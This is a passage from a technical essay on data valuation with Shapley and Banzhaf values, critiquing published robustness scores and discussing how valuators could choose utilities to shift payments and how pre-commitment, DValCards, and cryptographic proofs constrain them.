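X, Y and Z lie almost on a line, so their robustness score is high. On average, the arrow can turn 43.8° before any pair swaps, which gives an $R_1$ of 0.97. Yet moving the cost ratio from 0.5 to 0.6 turns the arrow by only 11.3° and reverses the entire ranking, because all three swap angles lie in that interval. The score is high because the ranking is stable for almost all other utilities, including ones nobody would use.

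Averaging over all directions causes the same problem with standard metrics. Accuracy is a constant plus $2\lambda - \gamma$, so its direction is $(2, -1)$, or −26.6°. Recall is proportional to $\lambda$, so its direction is 0°. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, has direction $(1, -\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of test cases that are positive. If at most half of the cases are positive, balanced accuracy lies between the other two, and all three metrics fit within 27°. The score, however, averages over the full 360°, including utilities that reward a model for missing ill patients.

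The units of the base utilities also affect the score. When MSE is mixed with mean absolute error (MAE), quoting prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies MSE values by a million but MAE values by only a thousand. This stretches the plotted points along the MSE axis until they look like a line, which pushes the score towards 1. The rankings under MSE and MAE may still disagree completely, with the swaps concentrated very close to the MAE direction. This could explain why Tamine and colleagues report a Shapley $R_{500}$ of 0.99 for this mixture on house prices in Ames, Iowa, but 0.72 on prices in California. The standard Ames data is in dollars, and the standard California data in hundreds of thousands of dollars.

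A better audit uses the sorted swap angles. The auditor can agree with the contributors on a range of defensible directions and report how many pairs swap within it. For X, Y and Z, with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.6, all three pairs swap. This takes no more computation than computing the average.

None of these counts measures payments. C ranks first under all four house-price utilities, but its payment from a $1 million pool ranges from $399,000 to $481,000. The plotted points can also show whether shares depend on the utility. If the points all lie on one line through the origin, every datapoint's share is the same under every mixture, because changing the direction multiplies all the values by the same factor. Shares can change while the ranking stays fixed if the line misses the origin. To find a group's share, the auditor adds up its members' coordinates and compares the total with the whole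 dataset's. As with cost ratios, the highest and lowest shares are at the ends of the agreed range, provided the total value doesn't reach zero within it. Between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.6$, Z's share falls from 36.7% to 21.8%.

### F1 and log-loss

F1 isn't a mixture of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, since it equals $2\lambda/(\pi + \gamma)$. Tamine and colleagues replace it with a linear approximation around $\lambda = \gamma = 0$, which is $2\lambda/\pi$. This has the same direction as recall. The approximation is accurate for a model that flags almost nobody, but useful models flag more cases than that. Around any other model, the direction of F1 is

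$$\left(1,\; -\frac{\lambda}{\pi+\gamma}\right) = \left(1,\; -\frac{\text{F1}}{2}\right).$$

For a model with an F1 of 0.8, this is $(1, -0.4)$, which is much closer to $(1, -0.5)$ for accuracy than to $(1, 0)$ for recall. An auditor would do better to approximate F1 around the performance of a model trained on a typical coalition.

Tamine and colleagues tested their approximation on samples of 50 datapoints and found that it reversed only about 1% or 2% of pairs, but their other results contradict this. On TITANIC, the Shapley rankings under accuracy and F1 have a correlation of −0.19, so they disagree on 59.5% of pairs. The rankings under accuracy and recall have a correlation of 0.77, so they disagree on 11.5%. If F1 and recall gave nearly the same ranking, these two percentages would be nearly equal.

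Log-loss depends on the predicted probabilities, so it is not a function of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that it falls outside their framework for classification metrics. On CREDIT, the rankings under accuracy and log-loss have a correlation of only 0.38, even though the Banzhaf score of 0.82 suggests a stable ranking. Someone who relied on the score could conclude that the metric hardly matters, although switching from accuracy to log-loss, a common alternative, would reverse the order of 31% of pairs.

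An auditor could add log-loss as a third base utility and give each datapoint three coordinates. Tamine and colleagues describe a method for any number of base utilities, which samples random directions and, for each one, takes the distance to the $p$-th nearest boundary where a pair swaps. This underestimates the turn needed for $p$ swaps, because the nearer boundaries may lie in different directions. Adding base utilities can also change the score greatly. CREDIT's Banzhaf score falls from 0.82 to 0.11 when the base utilities are accuracy, F1 and recall. It is simpler to put log-loss on the candidate list for the direct audit and report the ranges.

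### Errors in the published scores

Four of the eight Shapley scores are lower than the stated definition and sample size allow. With 100 datapoints, each half-turn contains 4,950 swap angles. The average turn is shortest if these angles form tight clusters of 500. At most 9.9 such clusters fit in 180°, so they are at least 18.2° apart on average, and a random direction is on average about a quarter of that distance, or 4.5°, from the nearest one. In general, $R_p$ can't be lower than $p$ divided by the number of pairs, which is 0.101 here. The scores for TITANIC, CREDIT, 2DPLANES and POL are all below this minimum, and the 2.6° for TITANIC is below the corresponding 4.5°.

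$R_p$ can also exceed its supposed maximum of 1 when $p$ is large. If 100 datapoints were evenly spaced around a circle, their swap angles would be evenly spaced too, and the average turn needed for 1,500 swaps would be 54.5°. That gives an $R_{1500}$ of 1.21.

The regression results fail another check. On a fixed test set, values under $R^2$ are a constant multiple of values under MSE, so the plotted points must lie on a line through the origin and the score must be 1. On the California data, Tamine and colleagues report scores of 0.70 for Shapley and 0.81 for Banzhaf. Anyone writing software for this audit could test it with the same two metrics.

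The correlations between exactly linear metrics have a similar problem. A pair can swap order only once within a half-turn, so the disagreements between successive metrics must add up. Under Banzhaf on CREDIT, recall and balanced accuracy disagree on 12% of pairs, and balanced accuracy and accuracy disagree on 32.5%. If balanced accuracy lies between the other two, recall and accuracy should disagree on 44.5%, but the reported correlation implies 21%. No fraction of positive cases makes the three figures consistent.

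These errors don't affect the geometry, which follows from linearity, but they mean an auditor should recalculate the scores before using them to compare datasets. The claim that the scores track rank correlations also has exceptions. On POL, Banzhaf has a higher $R_{500}$ than Shapley but a lower correlation between accuracy and F1.

### Can data selection identify the right utility?

An audit can show that the choice of utility matters without showing which utility to use. To choose, a valuator might propose training one model per utility, on the datapoints that utility ranks highest, and adopting the utility whose model performs best.

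In the house-price example, suppose a buyer can afford data from only two contributors. Plain MSE ranks C and A highest, and a model trained on their data has an MSE of 25. The other three utilities rank B and C highest, and a model trained on their data has an MSE of 9. The test rejects plain MSE but doesn't distinguish among the other three, under which B's payment ranges from $292,000 to $354,000. If the buyer could afford only one contributor, they would choose C under all four utilities, so the test would reject none.

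*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* gives a more basic reason for doubt, which is that utilities with very different best subsets can produce identical Shapley values. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of cases from three sources, and each of three clients has training data from a different source. Each client's Shapley value is 1/3, and any two clients together can handle two-thirds of the test cases. Now suppose clients 1 and 2 have the same data, covering the first two sources, and client 3 has data from the third. Each client's Shapley value is still 1/3, even though clients 1 and 3 together can handle every test case and clients 1 and 2 together can handle only two-thirds.

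The paper proves that this can happen with any set of Shapley values and any two subsets. In the worst case, a rule that compares two subsets using only the Shapley values is no more accurate than guessing. But the worst case covers every conceivable utility, and real learning algorithms produce a narrower range, so selection by Shapley value can do better in practice.

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* shows that poor selection isn't necessarily the utility's fault. The usual method picks the datapoints with the highest values, even if they all help with the same test cases. The paper's alternative, called NASH, calculates a separate Shapley value for each training point's effect on each validation case. It then adds training points one at a time, choosing the one that most increases

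$$-\sum_{v} \exp\big(-\lambda\,\hat u_v(M)\big),$$

where $\hat u_v(M)$ is the total value of the selected set $M$ for validation case $v$, and $\lambda$ is now a setting that controls how quickly the benefit of further help with the same case diminishes.

Suppose there are two validation cases. Records J and K are worth 0.6 and 0.4 for the first case, and L is worth 0.3 for the second. Their ordinary Shapley values under accuracy, averaged over both cases, are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, so the usual method selects J and K. With $\lambda = 5$, NASH also selects J first, but then selects L because J already improves the case that K would help with.

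NASH and the usual method both used validation accuracy as the utility, and NASH selected better training data in tests ranging from logistic regression to fine-tuning the language model Llama-2-7B. The usual method could also do worse than random selection when the utility was validation loss or MSE. A selection's performance therefore depends on the selection rule as well as the utility, so a valuator could make a favoured utility look better by choosing the rule.

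Someone must also decide how to score the selected models. Choosing between MSE and RMSE makes no difference, because both rank models in the same order. But accuracy and F1 may rank the selections differently. In that case, the test can't settle which of the two to use, because its result depends on that choice.

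## Fixing the utility in advance and proving it was used

Since no test can single out the right utility, contributors can best protect themselves against a search over utilities by making the valuator commit to one before it has their data. Diehl and Wilson warn that transparency about the utility may achieve little if the valuator can still choose any utility it likes.

### What the specification must contain

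Anything missing from the specification is a choice that the valuator can make later, after seeing the results.

| Item | What to fix | What the valuator could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm and hyperparameters | The type of model, its settings, and whether to tune them once or for each coalition | Retune until the favoured group gains |
| Fallback rule | The minimum coalition size, the score below it, and the score when training fails | Move credit away from contributors whose data is useful alone |
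| Metric and its scale | "RMSE in dollars", for example, and not just "prediction error" | Rescale the score |
| Test set | The population, the number of cases and who draws them | Add cases that the group's data helps with |
| Preprocessing | How to repair missing entries, and whether to do so for the full dataset or each coalition | Try several repairs |
| Semivalue | Shapley, Banzhaf or another rule | Switch to leave-one-out |
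| Sampling method | The number of random orders and the rule for stopping early | Keep sampling until the estimate looks good |
| Random seeds | How to draw the seeds for sampling and training | Try many seeds and report the best |
| Payment rule | Who counts as one contributor, and how values become money | Change what happens to negative values |

The safest way to set the seeds is to specify a procedure instead of a number. Once all the data is in, every contributor can submit a random number in a sealed envelope, and the sum of the numbers becomes the seed. If at least one contributor picks at random and everyone opens their envelope, nobody can control the seed.

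The payment rule also affects whether contributors have a reason to be honest. Sim and colleagues' honesty guarantee no longer holds if the mediator divides each value by a number that depends on the contributor's submission, as happens when a market splits a fixed pool in proportion to value. They say the mediator must set the conversion rate beforehand, for example from past data and discussion with the contributors.

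### Why the commitment must come first

Suppose the house-price analyst secretly owns contributor B. If A and C deliver their data in March and the specification isn't due until April, the analyst can try all four utilities and publish the one that pays B most, leaving no trace of the search.

Now suppose the analyst has to publish the specification in January, with only B's data available. B's data reduces the MSE by 19 on its own. The fallback rule raises B's value under MSE only if the contributors' datasets, each used alone, reduce the MSE by more than 19 on average. A's and C's data turn out to reduce it by 36 and 51, so the rule would raise B's value by 8.17. If they had reduced it by 10 and 5, the rule would have lowered B's value by 3.83. In January the analyst can't tell whether the rule will raise or lower B's value.

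An analyst who fixes the utility in advance can still guess which suppliers it will favor. If B is known to be the smallest supplier, the analyst can predict that a fallback rule will probably help B. An analyst who ran last year's valuation can search last year's data for a utility that favors a particular supplier, and the same suppliers will probably bring similar data this year. Contributors can limit this by fixing the specification for several years at the start, or by requiring their approval for any change.

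The specification also has to be public from the start. If analysts could keep it sealed, they could prepare four sealed specifications, one for each utility, and reveal only the most convenient one in April.

Committing to a utility in advance also binds honest analysts to their mistakes. An analyst who specified ordinary least squares but forgot to say how to score coalitions with fewer records than variables would have to improvise a rule partway through. A trial run on public or invented data before committing would catch most such gaps. For the gaps it misses, the specification could name someone to decide without seeing any of the values.

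### DValCards

Naggita and LaChance propose a standard document, the Data Valuation Card or DValCard, to accompany any use of data values. Their template has six sections:

- *Introduction*: who made the card, the version and the date.
- *System Flowchart*: where valuation happens in the wider process of preparing data and training a model.
- *DVal Candidate Data*: where the data came from and how the analyst preprocessed it.
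- *DVal Method*: the valuation rule, the learning algorithm, the performance metric and the evaluation data.
- *DVal Report*: how the values are distributed, and which data the analyst kept or removed.
- *Ethical Statement and Recommendations*: intended uses, risks, and legal and environmental considerations.

The sample card covers 1,600 handwritten digits from Dutch utility maps, each described by six measurements of its shape. The valuation rule is G-Shapley, a version of Data Shapley that replaces full retraining with quick gradient updates. The model is a logistic regression, scored by its accuracy on another 400 digits from the same source. The card also notes that the analysts deleted 1% of the entries for the experiment and filled the gaps by interpolation.

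According to the card, fives make up only 0.2% of the 1,280 highest-valued digits, which is about 3 of the roughly 160 fives in the data. Removing the lowest-valued fifth of the data made the classifier less accurate, so the card includes a warning against using these values to select training data for this task. A supplier of fives could learn from the card that its data was valued poorly, and which algorithm and metric produced that result. But it couldn't learn whether another reasonable metric would have valued fives more highly.

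Naggita and LaChance warn that, in payment schemes, control over the design of the algorithm may let data buyers artificially adjust prices at the expense of data owners. Yet the template has no field for several of the choices that make this possible, including the fallback rule, the scale of the metric, the sampling method, the random seeds and the payment rule. It also has no field for the alternatives the analyst tried. A careful analyst could describe some of these choices under *DVal Method*, but the sample card gives neither the number of random orders nor a seed.

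Adding fields to the card would be easy, but a larger problem is that an analyst can fill in the whole card after the valuation. Most of the first four sections don't depend on the results, so a market could require them before anyone delivers data and require the report afterwards. Naggita and LaChance expect that it may be hard to enforce the standard or persuade people to adopt it.

### What a cryptographic proof establishes

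Publishing a specification in advance is of little use if the analyst can secretly run something else later. *ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which hospitals sell patient data to a drug company for $1 million. The marketplace operator alters the scores to move 5% of the payout from a small rural hospital to a large client. The rural hospital sees only its own payment, and the regulator can't recompute the scores because it isn't allowed to see the patients' records.

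Their solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Each hospital first publishes a commitment to its data, and the buyer publishes one for its validation set. A commitment is a short code computed from a file. It reveals nothing about the file but prevents anyone from substituting a different one later. The operator then calculates the values and produces a proof that they follow from the committed files and the agreed valuation function. Each hospital receives only its own scores, and anyone can check the proof. In tests on 12 datasets, producing a proof took seconds to minutes, and checking it took less than 4.6 seconds.

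This would catch the operator who altered the scores, but not one who chose the valuation function to suit the large client. The house-price analyst could attach a valid proof of this kind to the shares under any of the four utilities. Wang and colleagues note that a malicious operator might bias the valuation function, but the proof prevents this only after the parties have agreed on a function.

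The need for a proof can also affect which function they agree on. Proving that thousands of models were retrained correctly would take far too much computation, and even the standard Shapley formula for nearest-neighbour classifiers was too slow. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a new utility that sorts patients into buckets with random hash functions and treats those in the same bucket as neighbours. The resulting values are close to those from the nearest-neighbour formula, but they don't depend on the drug company's own classifier. The specification should also include the hashing settings, such as the number of hash functions, which affects how similar two patients must be to share a bucket.

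*SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different technique, secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. A seller and a buyer first agree on a public specification that fixes the utility, the preprocessing, the training procedure, the hyperparameters and the method for generating random numbers. This specification covers much of the table above. The seller commits to its dataset, and the protocol checks that the seller uses the same data in the calculation. If either party departs from the agreed steps, the other can detect it and stop. At the end, both learn a single number, the improvement in the buyer's model.

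That number is one marginal contribution, so a sale by a single seller needs no fallback rule. Dividing money among several sellers would require many such numbers. In a test with a small image model, the main step of one assessment took about 2.4 hours and required 6,674 gigabytes of communication. At that rate, assessing the seven non-empty coalitions in the house-price example one after another would take almost 17 hours.

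SecDVA also estimates the effect of training instead of carrying it out. Its estimates correlated at between 0.825 and 0.971 with the measure of true value that Wang and colleagues chose. A contributor who accepts the protocol therefore accepts this approximation as part of the utility.

ZK-Value is designed for an operator who may cheat, whereas SecDVA assumes that the trading platform follows the rules and doesn't collude with either side, on the grounds that it has a reputation to protect. That assumption is hard to accept when the marketplace sells its own data alongside everyone else's.

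### The conflict over test data

SecDVA has the seller commit to its data in advance, but describes no such step for the buyer's test data. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier system, assumes that buyers are trustworthy because their main aim is to learn what the data is worth. But a buyer who is about to negotiate a price would also like the seller to see a low score, and could get one by testing on cases the seller's data doesn't help with.

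Showing the validation data to sellers would expose this, but Sim and colleagues point out that a seller who knows that data can discard whatever doesn't match it and earn more. They conclude that a valuation can reward honesty only if it depends on something the sellers don't know. ZK-DV, a rival to ZK-Value, requires buyers to disclose their validation data to sellers, so it lacks this protection.

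If the test set is hidden, whoever chooses it can still shift payments by changing the mix of patients in it. Suppose hospital E's records are worth 12 points of accuracy on elderly test patients and 4 on younger ones, and hospital Y's are worth 4 and 12. If half of the test patients are elderly, both hospitals are worth 8 points and split the payment pool equally. If 70% are elderly, E is worth 9.6 points and Y 6.4, so E gets 60% of the pool. Y can't tell why it earned less, because it can't see the test set.

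The buyer can commit to the test set before the data arrives, as in ZK-Value. This stops the buyer from swapping the test set later, but not from choosing a biased one at the start.

Publishing the rule for choosing test cases while hiding the cases themselves would help more. The rule could be, for example, that the test set is a random sample of next year's patients, half of them over 65. Sellers can then collect data that suits this population, which is what the buyer wants, but they can't tailor it to the particular patients in the test set. After the sellers are paid, an inspector can open the sealed set and check whether it fits the rule.

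This check needs a large test set. If the rule only says to draw patients at random from a population that is half elderly, about one in ten honest samples of 50 patients will be at least 60% elderly. A buyer could submit such a sample without arousing much suspicion, and it would raise E's share to 55%, or $50,000 more from a $1 million pool. With 400 patients, an honest draw would be this unbalanced only about 4 times in 100,000. Fixing the exact number of elderly patients would prevent this, but the buyer could still skew the sample on any characteristic that the rule doesn't mention.

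A third party, such as the trusted mediator in Sim and colleagues' scheme, could draw and hold the test set so that neither the buyer nor the sellers control it. Peng and colleagues object that a trusted central party is often unavailable or impractical. Only keeping a test set secret is a smaller job, though, because it doesn't require the sellers' data. Without that data, the third party can't search for the test set that most favours one of them. It must still have no stake in the outcome, and it needs a new test set for each round if it reveals the old one.

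When there is no separate validation set, Sim and colleagues score each contributor on the other contributors' data. This avoids the need for a third party's test set, but the scheme no longer fully satisfies the symmetry axiom. Two hospitals that contribute equally to every coalition may receive different rewards, because each is scored on the other's data but not on its own.

### Who agrees to the utility

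Diehl and Wilson argue that the axioms behind semivalues gain practical legitimacy only when the people affected agree on how to define and score the coalitions. To constrain the valuator, they suggest recording how it built the utility, choosing the utility by consensus, or having regulators set standards for each field.

Sim and colleagues suggest that contributors could discuss the model and, if necessary, settle its starting assumptions by majority vote. If A, B and C vote on the utility after seeing their shares under the four house-price utilities, A and C both choose plain MSE, which is the worst of the four for B. If they vote before anyone has run a valuation, they have more reason to consider which utility suits the task.

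In many markets the contributors have no vote. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 publicly disclosed data deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them. The sellers were often platforms or publishers that held other people's work. Reddit, for example, had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. A person who clicks "accept" on a platform's terms cannot negotiate a fallback rule. Data unions and cooperatives could negotiate for their members and hire someone who understands the choices.

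Jia and colleagues also want developers to automatically record where data came from and how they used it, including filtering, hyperparameters and training randomness. If the software also logged every valuation, including abandoned ones, the log would contain evidence of any search for a favorable utility. But a valuator could copy the stored predictions to a laptop and search there unrecorded, so the log is good evidence only if the predictions never leave the system that keeps it.

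A field-wide standard would leave fewer utility functions to choose from. A health regulator could set the penalty for a false alarm, the smallest group of patients worth training on and the make-up of the test population. Suppliers would then lobby over the standard. Under MSE, for example, the fallback rule reduces C's share of a $1 million pool by about $82,000, so C would have good reason to argue that even one contributor's data is enough to train on.

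As Jia and colleagues briefly describe them, neither of two European laws that bear on data markets requires a valuator to fix a utility in advance. The General Data Protection Regulation protects personal data through consent, individual rights and accountability. The Data Act gives people and businesses more access to data they help generate, and aims to make data-sharing contracts more balanced. DValCards are voluntary, and Diehl and Wilson present regulatory standards only as a possibility.

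Contributors could specify the utility function in a revenue-sharing contract without waiting for a new law, but few such contracts are public. Only 6 of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with the people who produced the data, and the revenue has been made public for only one of those, at $2,500. Where the terms are known, the buyer often pays a lump sum, so there is no utility to specify.
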